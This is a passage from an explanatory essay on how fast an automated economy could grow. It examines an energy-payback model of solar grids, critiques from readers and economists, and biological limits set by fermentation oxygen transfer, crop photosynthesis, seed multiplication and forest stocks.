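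Binder tested a 365-day forestry cycle in the versions of the model that combine old and new methods. The cycle changed the growth rate by 0.15 to 0.45 per year. If it lowered a growth rate of 1.7 per year by that much, the doubling time would rise from 4.9 months to between 5.4 and 6.7 months. This is a large effect for an industry as small as American forestry. It would presumably be even larger in an economy that got most of its materials from organisms, because the model's economy runs mainly on metals, machinery and fuel.

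### A power grid that could double in weeks

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops the restriction to existing methods and covers how fast energy production could grow with decades of further engineering. The limit on the growth rate is again one divided by the energy payback time. In an economy powered by today's solar panels, the payback time for electricity generation is about 1.6 years, longer than for any other sector Binder lists.

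The last section noted that a solar collector would have to be extremely thin to recover its production energy as fast as duckweed does. Binder's design is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, with two light-absorbing layers each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Steel staples hold it to the ground, and it only has to last a year. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, less than a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel and about five times as much as the dry duckweed.

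The complete system also needs wiring, power converters, batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron, and aluminium lines to carry electricity 1,000 kilometres. Binder estimates that it would produce the energy used to make it in 10.4 days. The factories that make the parts need energy too, and that matters more in a fast-growing economy, because each factory has had less time to run. His equation, with λ measured per day, is

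λ(10.4 + 154λ) = 1

The 10.4 is the energy for the grid itself, and the 154λ is the energy for the factories. Solving for λ gives a growth rate of 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days. Counting the time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

Across four designs, with and without storage and long-distance lines, the shortest doubling times range from 9 to 23 days. They stay between about ten days and a month even if every step of the supply chain delays materials by up to 12 days. With factories as heavy as today's, the doubling time would be 32 days before counting any delays.

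The design relies on solar layers that nobody yet makes at large scale, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Claude helped with the design and estimated that each factory would generally take two to three weeks to build, far less than the six months Binder gives as current best practice for a large industrial site. If construction actually took several months, the doubling time would be well above a month.

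These limits also account only for energy. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains. When he made energy free in his model of the present economy, the maximum growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year. Machine tools and steel then limited growth.

### Why algae could not power an economy

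Binder answers the algae argument at the end of Part 4. He accepts that organisms show that much faster copying is possible, but points out that algae can't generate electricity, hold a stable shape on a large scale or move energy over long distances. He concludes that nothing like algae could power a real economy.

This is right about algae on their own, but with help from machines, organisms can do all three jobs. Power stations burn wood, trees hold themselves up for centuries, and ships carry vegetable oil across oceans. But power stations and ships have their own payback times and lags, and trees grow slowly.

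Algae would also need far more land than solar panels. The record harvest from the Arizona ponds, at about 20 kilojoules per gram, averages 7 watts of chemical energy per square metre. A power station that converted 35 percent of that energy would deliver 2.5 watts of electricity, before subtracting the energy needed to stir the ponds and dry the crop. Binder's film would deliver about 40 watts from the same area in a sunny place.

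Binder is more cautious about advanced nanotechnology, meaning artificial machines that build things on a molecular scale. If these machines had to store power overnight and send it across a country, they would need the same kinds of batteries and cables as any other industry, and the doubling time would still be measured in weeks. But if they used power where and when they collected it, only the thickness of the solar layer would limit them, and he "cannot rule out doubling times of several days" on energy grounds.

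The claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about microscopic solar-powered factories therefore partly stands. Binder's calculation shows that energy wouldn't prevent such a factory from doubling in days, but it doesn't show that anyone could build one. The calculation helps the fly proposal less, because flies don't collect sunlight. Someone has to grow their feed across a wide area and bring it to them.

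### Chips, small machines and other objections to the model

One reader of the series thought advanced computer chips would be the main obstacle. Chipmaking is extremely complicated and its equipment takes a long time to order, so doubling production every year might be difficult however much money people spent. Binder replied in the comments, as djbinder, that chips make up only a small share of the equipment his economy needs, and that builders could make up for long lead times by expanding chip production in advance. He admitted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the larger sectors in his data.

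His answer works better for an economy that has been growing steadily for years than for one that is just starting, because ordering early only helps if suppliers exist to take the orders. The reader suggested that chips might hold up the fourth doubling rather than the first. That is hard to settle with the model, because it assumes each industry can expand by repeating what it does now. The model also assumes that researchers have already developed the robots and AI. Binder agrees that growth could slow considerably if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as he expects.

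Another reader argued that the model predicted growth that was too slow, because many industrial processes speed up in proportion as everything shrinks. The reader estimated that machine shops one-fifth the normal size could double in number in about five weeks, compared with roughly a year for full-sized shops with human staff. The small shops would multiply first and build full-sized equipment later.

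Bacteria grow so quickly partly because molecules have only about a thousandth of a millimetre to travel, which gives the idea some support. But the reader conceded that ovens and electric motors don't follow the rule, and a factory needs both. Different parts of construction also scale differently, so the overall gain is hard to estimate.

Permits could also cause delays. Binder argues that regulation would slow automation but couldn't stop it everywhere, since any country that allowed it would quickly become much richer. He also discusses competitive pressure in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview from July 2026. His argument is a reasonable answer to the worry that growth would never start, but it is less useful for estimating a doubling time, because a single delay is very different from one that recurs with every new plant. If each finished plant had to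 wait six months for inspectors to approve it, those months would add to the lag every time.

In September 2026, Vasco Grilo made a more general criticism in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo 2026), a repost of the same interview. He thought Binder had shown that very fast growth was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. This criticism is fair, because the model finds the fastest path for a planner who puts almost everything into growth, and real owners might prefer to spend the money. Binder expects competition between countries and companies to keep investment high, but we can't confirm this from his tables.

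### Economists who expect decades

Several economists think growth will stay slow for much longer. Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that production depends on its weakest links. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their paper suggests that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

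A simple example shows why weak links matter so much. Suppose a product requires many tasks in fixed proportions, all equally expensive, and AI makes half of them free. The same budget then buys twice as much. If AI later automates 60 percent of the tasks, the budget buys 2.5 times as much, a further gain of only 25 percent. The big gains come when AI automates the last few tasks. If those are the hardest to automate, growth can look ordinary for a long time.

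Binder uses the same arithmetic to reach a different conclusion. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years, and he expects that by then someone would have automated the last task. So he and the economists mostly disagree about how soon AI will be able to do nearly everything, which Binder's calculation assumes it already can.

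The historical record seems to support the economists. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, the sceptical side observes that American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for more than a century, which means doubling about every 35 years. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers transformed daily life without changing that rate much. The other side replies that AI could be different if it can substitute for human workers, which none of those inventions did. Binder adds that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because they would have no one to staff extra factories if they built them.

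That reply is persuasive about labour, but moving workers to the remaining task helps only if more workers can finish it sooner. Ten times as many people can plant ten times as much sugarcane, but the cane won't ripen earlier. Extra workers also can't speed up some steps in commissioning a factory, such as growing a test batch to see whether it stays free of contamination. An industry supplied by living organisms could still face these waits after AI had automated every job.

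## Whether cells or vessels limit a fermentation plant

Growing a test batch takes time partly because operators can't start a large tank straight from a frozen vial. Commercial baker's yeast doubles about every 3.5 hours, so one gram in a 200-cubic-metre tank would need roughly 70 hours to reach the density at which a production run normally begins. The plant's biggest tank would sit nearly idle for those three days, and a stray microbe could take it over.

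Operators avoid this with a seed train, a series of ever larger cultures, each supplying the cells for the next. Only the last stage occupies the large tank.

### From a frozen vial to a full tank

In *Scale-Up Economics for Cultured Meat*, Humbird (2020) examined whether factories could grow meat from animal cells cheaply enough to sell as food. To check his methods, he first modelled a baker's yeast factory. His cost estimate of $1.89 per kilogram of dry yeast was within a few percent of the cost he inferred from market prices, so the model is a reasonable guide to an ordinary fermentation plant.

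Technicians start with cells from a frozen bank and grow them through four laboratory cultures until they have about 3 kilograms of yeast. The yeast then passes through five sizes of tank, multiplying about sevenfold in each:

| Stage | Number and size of tanks | Dry yeast per tank at start | Dry yeast per tank at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seed tank | 1 × 0.5 m³ | 3 kg | 20 kg |
| Second seed tank | 1 × 3.4 m³ | 20 kg | 142 kg |
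| Third seed tank | 1 × 24 m³ | 142 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Final seed tanks | 2 × 85 m³ | 500 kg | 3,510 kg |
| Production tanks | 6 × 200 m³ | 1,170 kg | 8,220 kg |

Preparing the seed yeast takes about a week. A production run starts with 78 cubic metres of liquid containing 15 grams of dry yeast per litre. Pumps add molasses gradually to keep the yeast from making alcohol, and compressors blow in air from below. After about 16 hours the tank holds 120 cubic metres at nearly 70 grams per litre. Bubbles and foam take up the rest of the tank.

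The operator then drains the tank and separates the yeast from the liquid with centrifuges and filters. Before the next run, the crew washes the tank, sterilises it with steam and refills it. Humbird allows 24 hours from the start of one run to the start of the next, which leaves about 8 hours for these steps.

A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings. At 3.5 hours per doubling, this would take just under 10 hours, but the run lasts 16 hours because growth slows towards the end. Including the time between runs, the yeast in a production tank averages one doubling every 8.5 hours.

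Animal cells take far longer. Humbird gives a doubling time of 24 to 48 hours for cells that might be used for meat, and expects months of seed cultures before a production run of several days to a week. Engineers also have to enlarge the cultures in small steps, because many animal cells stop growing or die if spread too thinly. Humbird recommends a five- to tenfold increase per stage, while *Environmental Impacts of Cultured Meat* gives fourfold as the convention.

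*Innovations, Challenges, and Regulatory Pathways in Cultured Meat for a Sustainable Future* describes a seed train that turns 10,000 cells into 10 trillion in about 30 doublings. According to this review, that is enough for a tonne of meat. But Humbird's cells weigh only 1.5 to 3 billionths of a gram each, so 10 trillion would weigh 15 to 30 kilograms. Growing a tonne from the same 10,000 cells would take 35 or 36 doublings, or five to ten weeks if the cells divided without pause.

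### How oxygen caps the output of a tank

Yeast and many bacteria need oxygen to turn sugar into new cells efficiently, but a litre of water in contact with air at 30 °C holds only about 0.23 millimoles of oxygen. A dense culture can use 150 millimoles per litre per hour, which would exhaust that supply in under six seconds. The plant therefore has to keep bubbling air through the culture, and the rate at which oxygen passes from the bubbles into the liquid limits how fast the culture can grow.

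Engineers write this oxygen transfer rate as

OTR = kLa × (C* − C)

where C* is the most oxygen the liquid could hold, C is what it holds now, and kLa measures how readily oxygen crosses from gas to liquid. Finer bubbles, harder stirring and more air all raise kLa. In microbial tanks it reaches about 800 per hour, according to Humbird. With a gap of 0.2 millimoles per litre between C* and C, that gives 160 millimoles per litre per hour.

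Humbird sets the limit at 150 for a bubble column, a tall tank mixed by rising air instead of a stirrer. Above that, the tank foams excessively or the gas starts to blow the liquid out. He regards 200 as about the highest rate for any fermentation.

Suppose each mole of oxygen supports 32 grams of new dry cells, or one gram of cells per gram of oxygen. At 150 millimoles per litre per hour, a tank can then make at most

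0.150 × 32 = 4.8 grams of cells per litre per hour

If a vessel already holds 50 grams of cells per litre and can add only 4.8 grams per litre each hour, the growth rate is 4.8 / 50 = 0.096 per hour. The doubling time is then ln 2 / 0.096, or 7.2 hours, even if the strain could divide every 20 minutes in a flask.

The yield per mole of oxygen depends on the organism and what it eats. Humbird's chemical equation for baker's yeast on sugar works out at 46 grams. Cells fed on ethanol need much more oxygen. *Single Cell Protein Production From Ethanol* (Almeida Benalcázar, van Winden and colleagues, 2025) models a tank of such cells, and its equation implies only 15.5 grams.

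| Cells and food | Dry cells per mole of oxygen | Maximum output at 150 mmol/L/h | Doubling time at 50 g/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 32 g | 4.8 g/L/h | 7.2 hours |
| Baker's yeast on sugar (Humbird) | 46 g | 6.9 g/L/h | 5.0 hours |
| Cells on ethanol (Almeida Benalcázar and colleagues) | 15.5 g | 2.3 g/L/h | 15 hours |

These doubling times apply while the density stays at 50 grams per litre. In a closed tank the cells accumulate but the oxygen supply doesn't increase, so growth becomes linear. At 4.8 grams per litre per hour, going from 50 to 100 grams per litre takes more than 10 hours, and going from 100 to 200 would take twice as long.

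Faster-growing organisms reach the oxygen limit sooner. With the yield in the worked example, *Vibrio natriegens* doubling every 23 minutes would run short of oxygen at less than 3 grams of cells per litre, while baker's yeast doubling every 3.5 hours would reach 24 grams per litre first. From then on, both would produce 4.8 grams of cells per litre per hour.

A faster-growing strain would save little time in Humbird's yeast tank. By his figures, the tank reaches its oxygen limit at about 34 grams of yeast per litre, roughly five hours into the run. Suppose a strain could divide instantly whenever it had oxygen, without wasting sugar on alcohol. It would be at the limit from the first minute, but by a rough estimate this would shorten the 24-hour cycle by less than two hours.

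### Heat, mixing and waste

Growing cells give off heat roughly in proportion to the oxygen they use. Almeida Benalcázar and colleagues use 460 kilojoules per mole. For 100 cubic metres of culture at the oxygen limit, that gives

100,000 litres × 0.150 moles per litre per hour × 460 kilojoules = 6.9 million kilojoules per hour

or about 1.9 megawatts. Humbird's equation for yeast implies slightly more heat per mole, which would raise the figure to 2.2 megawatts. Without cooling, the lower figure would warm the tank by about 16 °C in an hour, and yeast that started at 30 °C would soon be too hot to grow.

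Cooling also gets harder as tanks get bigger. A tank twice as wide and twice as tall makes eight times as much heat but has only four times as much wall to lose it through. Large tanks therefore need internal coils or a loop that pumps the broth through an outside heat exchanger. In Humbird's factory, compressing the air takes about 1.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of yeast, and chilling takes another 0.8.

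Even a tank with enough air and cooling overall can have places where cells run short of oxygen or sugar. Mixing takes tens to hundreds of seconds in tanks of tens to hundreds of cubic metres, according to *Changes in Oxygen Availability during Glucose-Limited Chemostat Cultivations of Penicillium chrysogenum*. A dense culture can use up its dissolved oxygen in a few seconds, well before mixing replenishes it, and cells drift in and out of the depleted regions. Fu, Verderame and colleagues (2014), in *Exometabolome analysis reveals hypoxia at the up-scaling*, followed a yeast process from the laboratory to a 10,000-litre tank. At that size the cells ran short of oxygen and, unable to burn their sugar completely, began making unwanted by-products.

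Waste can slow growth before a lack of oxygen does, especially with animal cells, which release ammonia and lactate and have no tough outer wall to keep the waste out. In *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat*, the journal version of his analysis, Humbird (2021) simulated a 20-cubic-metre tank of cells with an ordinary metabolism. Ammonia stopped the batch after two doublings, at only 7 grams of wet cells per litre. Cells engineered to waste less reached 110 grams per litre, at which point carbon dioxide had also become a limit. Even these cells release about one molecule of carbon dioxide for every molecule of oxygen they use. More bubbles would carry the carbon dioxide away, but bursting bubbles kill animal cells.

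For the same reason, operators can't aerate animal cells as hard as yeast. Humbird puts the practical oxygen limit for animal cells below 50 millimoles per litre per hour, and when he wrote, nobody was growing them in tanks larger than 25 cubic metres. He also recalculated the yeast factory's output with a 24-hour doubling time, 20-cubic-metre tanks and an oxygen limit of 25 millimoles per litre per hour. For about the same investment, it would make a tenth as much yeast. *Stem Cells for Cultured Meat*, a 2026 review, still lists oxygen, mixing, mechanical damage and waste among the obstacles to larger tanks.

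### Better strains

When a tank is short of oxygen, a strain that grows faster raises output little, but one that turns more of its food into cells can help. In the ethanol model, raising the cells' maximum rate of food uptake did not significantly change output. Raising the yield by 10 percent increased output by 18 to 20 percent, because the cells burned less ethanol per gram of growth and so needed less oxygen.

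Yeast grown on sugar behaves the same way. Humbird's yeast makes 0.50 grams of cells per gram of sugar, and the best reported yield is 0.54. That small increase would cut the share of the sugar's energy that the yeast burns from about 32 to 26 percent, so each mole of oxygen would support roughly 30 percent more yeast. There isn't much room for improvement beyond that.

Heat-tolerant strains would mainly save money on cooling. Genomatica, a biotechnology company advising the US renewable-energy laboratory NREL, recommended such a yeast for making oils. Almeida Benalcázar and colleagues calculated that running their tank at 45 °C instead of 30 °C would improve oxygen transfer by only 4 percent. But the plant could then use ordinary cooling water, which costs a quarter to an eighth as much as chilled water to remove the same amount of heat.

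The gains can be much larger when the product isn't the cells themselves. If an engineered yeast makes a tenth of a gram of a drug per litre, a better strain might make 10 grams per litre in the same tank. That hundredfold improvement equals nearly seven doublings of output without new vessels. Gains this large are most plausible for drugs and other products that start at very low concentrations, and much less plausible for bulk materials, because producers already turn a large share of the sugar into product.

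### Continuous culture and pure oxygen

In continuous culture, pumps add fresh food and remove broth at the same rate, so production never has to stop to empty the tank. The cells settle at a growth rate that replaces those removed. Marlow Foods made the meat substitute Quorn this way in the 1980s, growing a fungus in a 155-cubic-metre vessel 50 metres tall.

Humbird's yeast tanks grow cells for 16 hours out of every 24, so running around the clock at the same average rate would raise output by half. If the tanks stayed at their oxygen limit all day, producing 6.9 grams per litre per hour, 120 cubic metres of broth would make almost 20 tonnes a day, 2.8 times the batch process's net 7 tonnes.

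Contamination or evolution can end a long run. An engineered cell usually gains nothing from making a drug, so mutants that stop making it can grow faster and take over. Operators can compromise by harvesting only part of a culture and then refilling the tank. *Using techno-economic modelling to determine the minimum cost possible* notes that this method has produced the densest cultures of oil-making yeasts.

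A continuous process raises output per cubic metre of tank about as much for animal cells as for yeast. In perfusion, a filter removes waste while keeping the cells in the tank. Humbird compared a perfusion factory with 96 tanks of 2 cubic metres and a batch factory with 24 tanks of 20 cubic metres. The two made nearly the same amount of meat, so perfusion produced about 2.5 times as much per cubic metre. But its meat cost $51 per kilogram instead of $37, because small tanks and filters are expensive for what they produce.

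Pure oxygen raises the limit further. Air is 21 percent oxygen, and Almeida Benalcázar and colleagues estimate that replacing it with pure oxygen would make their 600-cubic-metre tank four times as productive. In the model, the tank makes 7.2 tonnes of cells an hour at a density of 114 grams per kilogram of broth. The tank hasn't been built, and it would be hard to keep cool because the cells would give off about 59 megawatts of heat. Its whole contents would have to pass through heat exchangers every seven and a half minutes, and on each pass the cells would cool by 15 °C and run out of oxygen.

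The cells also absorb only 27 percent of the oxygen, so the plant would need equipment to recover the rest. Additives that keep bubbles from merging could help, with or without extra gas. The model predicts that tripling kLa this way would slightly more than double the cell density, but that would make cooling harder still.

These gains don't simply multiply. Above about 150 grams of dry cells per kilogram, the broth thickens and oxygen moves through it poorly. Almeida Benalcázar and colleagues cite an earlier report of yeast growing on glucose at 16 grams per kilogram of broth per hour, with improved oxygen transfer. If an operator could sustain that rate all year, a tank would make about 6.5 times as much as it would in Humbird's batch process.

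### Products that need no oxygen

Yeast can make alcohol without oxygen, so the air supply doesn't limit production. The process also produces much less heat, since turning sugar into alcohol releases about one-thirtieth as much heat as burning the sugar. Humbird notes that anaerobic processes also need less equipment and less protection against contamination than aerobic ones.

Product concentration then becomes a limit, because alcohol eventually stops the yeast that makes it. A tank that reaches 100 grams of alcohol per litre and can start again every 12 to 24 hours makes 4.2 to 8.3 grams per litre per hour, about 1.7 to 3.4 times the output of Humbird's yeast process by weight.

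That is a useful gain for alcohol and for some other simple chemicals that can be made the same way. It doesn't help much with protein or other cell material, because cells get little energy from sugar without oxygen and so produce few new cells. Alcohol production also still needs plenty of feedstock, since about half the weight of the sugar leaves the tank as carbon dioxide.

### Open ponds

An open pond needs no steel tank, sterile pipework or sugar, and algae make their own oxygen in sunlight. The ponds in Arizona described earlier produced 31 grams of dry algae per square metre per day. At that rate, it would take about 23 hectares of ponds to match the net output of one of Humbird's yeast tanks. If the water were 20 centimetres deep, each litre would produce roughly 1/700 as much as a litre in the oxygen-limited tank in the worked example.

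This comparison slightly undervalues ponds, because the algae collect their own energy while the yeast depends on fields of cane or beet. The main advantage of ponds is that they could be easier to build than fermenters. Algae could fill a new pond within days, so expansion would depend on how quickly people could prepare land and supply water and carbon dioxide. That might be faster than making fermenters, but output would still grow only as fast as the area of the ponds.

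Sugar-fed organisms would do badly in the same ponds. Wild microbes would get in and eat the sugar, and the still surface would supply much less oxygen than a column of bubbles does.

### What another doubling takes

The 6.5-fold improvement in yeast output equals 2.7 doublings, so an industry that doubled every week would use it up in 19 days. It would then have to double its tank volume every week.

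Extra volume is cheaper in larger tanks, up to a point. *Aeration costs in stirred-tank and bubble column bioreactors* (Humbird, Davis and McMillan, 2017) reports that the cost of supplying oxygen fell considerably between 200 and 500 cubic metres, but only marginally between 500 and 1,000. In the yeast factory, however, the six production tanks account for only about a third of the cost of purchased equipment, and the air compressors for nearly a fifth. Installation, buildings and engineering bring the total cost to 4.5 times the price of the equipment.

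The factory costs $69 million and makes 17,300 tonnes of dry yeast a year. At a mid-range wholesale price of $2.50 per kilogram, it would earn about $19 million a year after the costs of molasses, energy, labour and upkeep, which gives a payback time of 3.7 years. If the owners reinvested all these earnings and new plants opened immediately, the industry would double in about two and a half years.

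If output rose 6.5-fold at no extra cost, the payback time would fall to about seven months and the doubling time to just under five months. These figures are very optimistic, because the plant would need more compressors, coolers and centrifuges to handle the extra yeast, and selling that much more would probably lower the price. They also leave out the time needed to build each plant.

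## How fast the supply of crops, timber and other feedstock can grow

Humbird's yeast factory makes 17,300 tonnes of yeast a year, which takes about 35,000 tonnes of sugar. At a typical 7 tonnes of sugar per hectare, that means roughly 5,000 hectares of sugarcane. A second factory needs another 5,000 hectares, unless farmers can raise their yields or the owners can feed the yeast something else.

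### Why crops stop growing exponentially

A seedling grows exponentially because each new leaf catches more light, which provides the energy for further leaves. Many crop seedlings double their weight in three to seven days. Exponential growth ends when the leaves of neighbouring plants meet. By then the crop intercepts about 90 percent of the usable light, and new leaves mostly shade older ones.

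From then on, the amount of light limits how much each hectare can grow. Crop scientists test this by weighing samples of a crop through the season and plotting the weights against the total light the crop has intercepted. *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield* (Zhu, Long and Ort, 2010) reports that the plot is a straight line "surprisingly often". The American Phytopathological Society puts the slope at about 1.4 grams of dry plant per megajoule of intercepted sunlight when the crop has enough water and nutrients.

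If the crop intercepts 17 megajoules of sunlight per square metre per day, it gains about 24 grams per square metre, or 240 kilograms per hectare, a day. At that rate, a crop that already weighs 2.4 tonnes per hectare takes 10 days to double. The next doubling takes 20 days and the one after that 40, by which time many crops have ripened and stopped growing.

### How much sunlight plants can use

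Plants store only a small part of the energy in sunlight. Wheat, rice, soybeans and most trees use a form of photosynthesis called C3. Maize, sugarcane and miscanthus, a tall perennial grass, use another form called C4. Zhu and colleagues calculated the most that each could store at 30 °C:

| Stage | Energy left, C3 plants (%) | Energy left, C4 plants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the leaf | 100 | 100 |
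| Light of usable wavelengths | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Light the leaf absorbs | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| After the extra energy of bluer light turns to heat | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Energy stored as sugar | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| After photorespiration | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| After the plant's other respiration | 4.6 | 6.0 |

Photorespiration happens when the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide captures oxygen instead, and the plant spends energy correcting this. C4 plants largely avoid it by concentrating carbon dioxide around the enzyme, which takes less energy than it saves at today's carbon dioxide levels. This advantage would disappear if atmospheric carbon dioxide rose to nearly 700 parts per million, according to *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy* (2008).

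Crops in the field usually reach about a third of these limits. A modern soybean variety in Illinois stored about 1.5 percent of the sunlight it intercepted. Miscanthus does much better. One crop in northern Europe stored an average of 7.8 percent of the energy in the usable wavelengths over a season, equivalent to 3.8 percent of the energy in all sunlight. *Photosynthetic energy conversion efficiency* (Slattery and Ort, 2015), which draws on 164 studies of crops grown without much stress, also describes typical efficiency as less than half the theoretical maximum.

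Much of the gap arises because leaves use bright light less efficiently. In dim light, a leaf can use more than 80 percent of the photons it absorbs, but this can fall to 25 percent at half of full sunlight and to less than 10 percent in full sunlight. The top leaves of a crop therefore waste most of the light they absorb, while the lower leaves get too little. Breeders could let more light reach the lower leaves by changing the angle of the leaves or making the upper ones paler.

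Other ways to raise yields have mostly run out. The soybeans in Illinois already intercepted 89 percent of the usable light over the season and put 60 percent of their energy into the beans. Chinese rice yields rose from 5.4 to 6.4 tonnes per hectare between 1987 and 1997, a rate that would double them in about 40 years. They showed no clear increase over the next ten years.

Zhu and colleagues think that better photosynthesis could more than double the potential yield of major crops. Even if every crop tripled its efficiency and reached the theoretical limit, the gain would equal only 1.6 doublings, which an industry that doubled every year would use up in 19 months. Yields might also rise less than photosynthesis. When experimenters raised the carbon dioxide around the Illinois soybeans, leaf photosynthesis increased by 23 percent but the bean harvest by only 15 percent.

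### What a hectare produces

The world grain yields in the table below are the 2026 harvest forecasts in WAM's *Global maize, wheat and rice output projected to fall from record levels* (2026) divided by the 2021 areas in *The Role of Soil Microbial Consortia in Sustainable Cereal Crop Residue Management*, so they are approximate. The sugarcane and miscanthus figures are typical values for commercial crops.

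| Crop | Tonnes per hectare per year | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat, world average | 3.7 | Grain |
| Rice, world average | 3.4 | Milled rice |
| Maize, world average | 6.4 | Grain |
| Soybeans, Illinois trial | 8.8 | Whole plant, including 4.6 tonnes of beans |
| Sugarcane | 7–10 | Sugar |
| Miscanthus | 10–25 | Dry stems |
| Duckweed | 25 | Dry plants |
| Microalgae, Arizona ponds | 113 | Dry algae |

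The duckweed figure is a calculation. If a pond holds 20 grams of dry duckweed per square metre and the plants double every two days, someone who harvests continuously can remove about 7 grams per square metre a day. Over a year that comes to 25 tonnes per hectare. Real ponds can yield more or less, depending on the weather and the nutrients in the water.

The algae figure assumes that the ponds could sustain their four-month average all year, which would be difficult in winter. But algae have an advantage over annual crops because they don't have to start again from bare soil each year. Miscanthus has a similar advantage. In the American Midwest, it covers the ground four weeks before maize does and stays green four weeks longer. As a result, it produces 60 percent more plant matter with almost the same efficiency.

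Farmers who switched from wheat to faster-growing plants could get several times as much material from the same land. But they can make the switch only once, and after that output again depends on how much land or water they can bring into use.

### Seed and cuttings

Before planting more land, farmers need seed or cuttings. The multiplication ratio is the number of units of planting material that one unit yields in a crop cycle. In India, farmers sow 100 to 125 kilograms of wheat per hectare, according to the Directorate of Economics and Statistics' *General Seed Rate of Sowing for Important Field Crops* (2021). At the world average harvest of 3.7 tonnes per hectare, each kilogram of seed yields about 33 kilograms. Maize has a much higher ratio, about 320, because farmers sow only 20 kilograms per hectare. However, the best maize is hybrid, and farmers can't replant its grain without losing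 yield.

If the ratio is R and each cycle takes time T, the planting material multiplies by Rⁿ after n cycles. Its average doubling time is

T·ln 2 / ln R

For spring wheat, which takes about four months, this gives 120 × 0.693 / 3.5, or 24 days. The next table compares wheat with slower crops. All values except the wheat ratio are rounded and typical of commercial growing.

| Crop | Time to first harvest | Time to new planting material | Multiplication ratio | Doubling time of planting material |
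|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring wheat | 4 months | 4 months | 33 | 24 days |
| Sugarcane | 1 year | 1 year | 10 | 3.6 months |
| Miscanthus | 2–3 years | 2 years | 10–30 | 5–7 months |
| Short-rotation willow | 4 years | 1 year | 10–20 | 3–4 months |
| Pine for timber | 25 years or more | 10 years | 1,000 | 1 year |

Sugarcane has a low ratio of harvest to planted material because growers plant several tonnes of stem pieces per hectare. Growers multiply miscanthus by digging up and dividing its underground stems. A pine produces thousands of seeds, but only after about ten years. Laboratories can multiply some of these crops faster by growing many small plants from pieces of tissue.

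The supply of planting material would seriously limit how fast a newly designed crop could expand. Wheat seed usually goes through four or five generations between the plant breeder and the farmer, according to *Wheat Seed Production in Developing Countries*, a guide from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. If each kilogram sown yields 33, four generations turn one kilogram into about 1,200 tonnes, enough for 10,000 hectares. Producing enough seed for all the world's wheat land would take seven generations, which is seven years with one crop a year and more than two years even with three.

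For existing crops, land runs out much sooner than seed. If farmers sowed the whole 2026 wheat harvest, it would cover about 7.2 billion hectares, more than half of Earth's land. The world now has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland. Even if people could farm every desert and mountain, cropland could double only three times. An industry that relied on crops and doubled every year would reach that limit within three years, and farmers would first have to clear, drain or irrigate the new land.

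### Planting trees for a market that doubles every year

Timber growers also have to plant for the demand they expect when the trees mature. Suppose demand for timber doubles every year and trees take 20 years to grow. In 20 years, the industry will need 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much timber as today. If yields per hectare stay the same, growers must plant about a million times the area they are harvesting now.

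The wood harvest could not grow a millionfold. Industry uses about 1.96 billion cubic metres of wood a year. The world's forests contain an average of 152 cubic metres per hectare, so this is equivalent to clearing about 13 million hectares a year. Planting a million times that area would take the land of roughly a thousand Earths.

The same rule applies to any crop. The area planted has to exceed the area harvested by a factor of 2 raised to the number of doublings that occur while the crop grows:

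| Growing time | Demand doubles every year | Demand doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years (fast softwood) | 1 million | 1.1 trillion |
| 6 years (eucalyptus) | 64 | 4,096 |
| 1 year (sugarcane) | 2 | 4 |
| 90 days (fast annual crop) | 1.2 | 1.4 |

A 90-day crop can therefore support yearly doubling for as long as there is land to plant, but not weekly doubling, which would require growers to plant about 7,400 times the area they were harvesting. Of the plants described here, only duckweed and algae grow fast enough to keep that ratio small, and builders would still have to double the area of ponds every week.

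Breeding or genetic engineering could shorten the time trees take to grow. Shortening it from 20 years to 6 would reduce the planting factor from a million to 64. But an industry growing this fast would have little reason to wait for trees while it could use a short-cycle crop or cut down existing trees.

### Living off standing forests

The world's forests cover 4.14 billion hectares and hold 630 billion cubic metres of wood (FAO, 2025). Industry harvested 1.96 billion cubic metres in 2024 (FAO, *Global forest products trade and production show signs of recovery in 2024*, 2025). The standing stock is equal to about 320 years of industrial harvests at that rate.

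An exponentially growing industry would get through it much sooner. If the harvest starts at H per year and grows at the rate λ, the total cut by time t is (H/λ)(e^(λt) − 1). Setting this equal to the stock S gives the number of doublings the stock can supply:

log₂(1 + λS/H)

The table gives the results for three parts of the world's forest, ignoring regrowth. The two smaller areas are assumed to hold the world average of 152 cubic metres of wood per hectare, from Vikaspedia's *Global forest resources assessment*. Planted forests are often young, so the last row probably overstates their wood volume.

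| Forest | Wood (billion m³) | Doublings if the harvest doubles yearly | Doublings if it doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forests | 630 | 7.8 | 13.5 |
| Forests managed mainly for production | 183 | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| Planted forests | 47 | 4.2 | 9.8 |

If the harvest doubled every year, forests managed for production could supply wood for six years, by which time the harvest would be 64 times its present size. Slow-growing trees therefore need not delay the early growth of an industry, which is a strong reply to the planting calculation. People remove about 4 billion cubic metres of wood a year and use about half of it as fuel, according to Down To Earth's *Global industrial wood production peaks, demand likely to rise through 2050*. If the industry also had to replace that fuel, it would lose about one doubling.

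An industry that doubled every week would use up all the world's forests in just over three months. It would complete more doublings than a slower-growing industry because it would spend less time at each size and so use less wood. It would still have to cut down half of all the trees on Earth in the final week.

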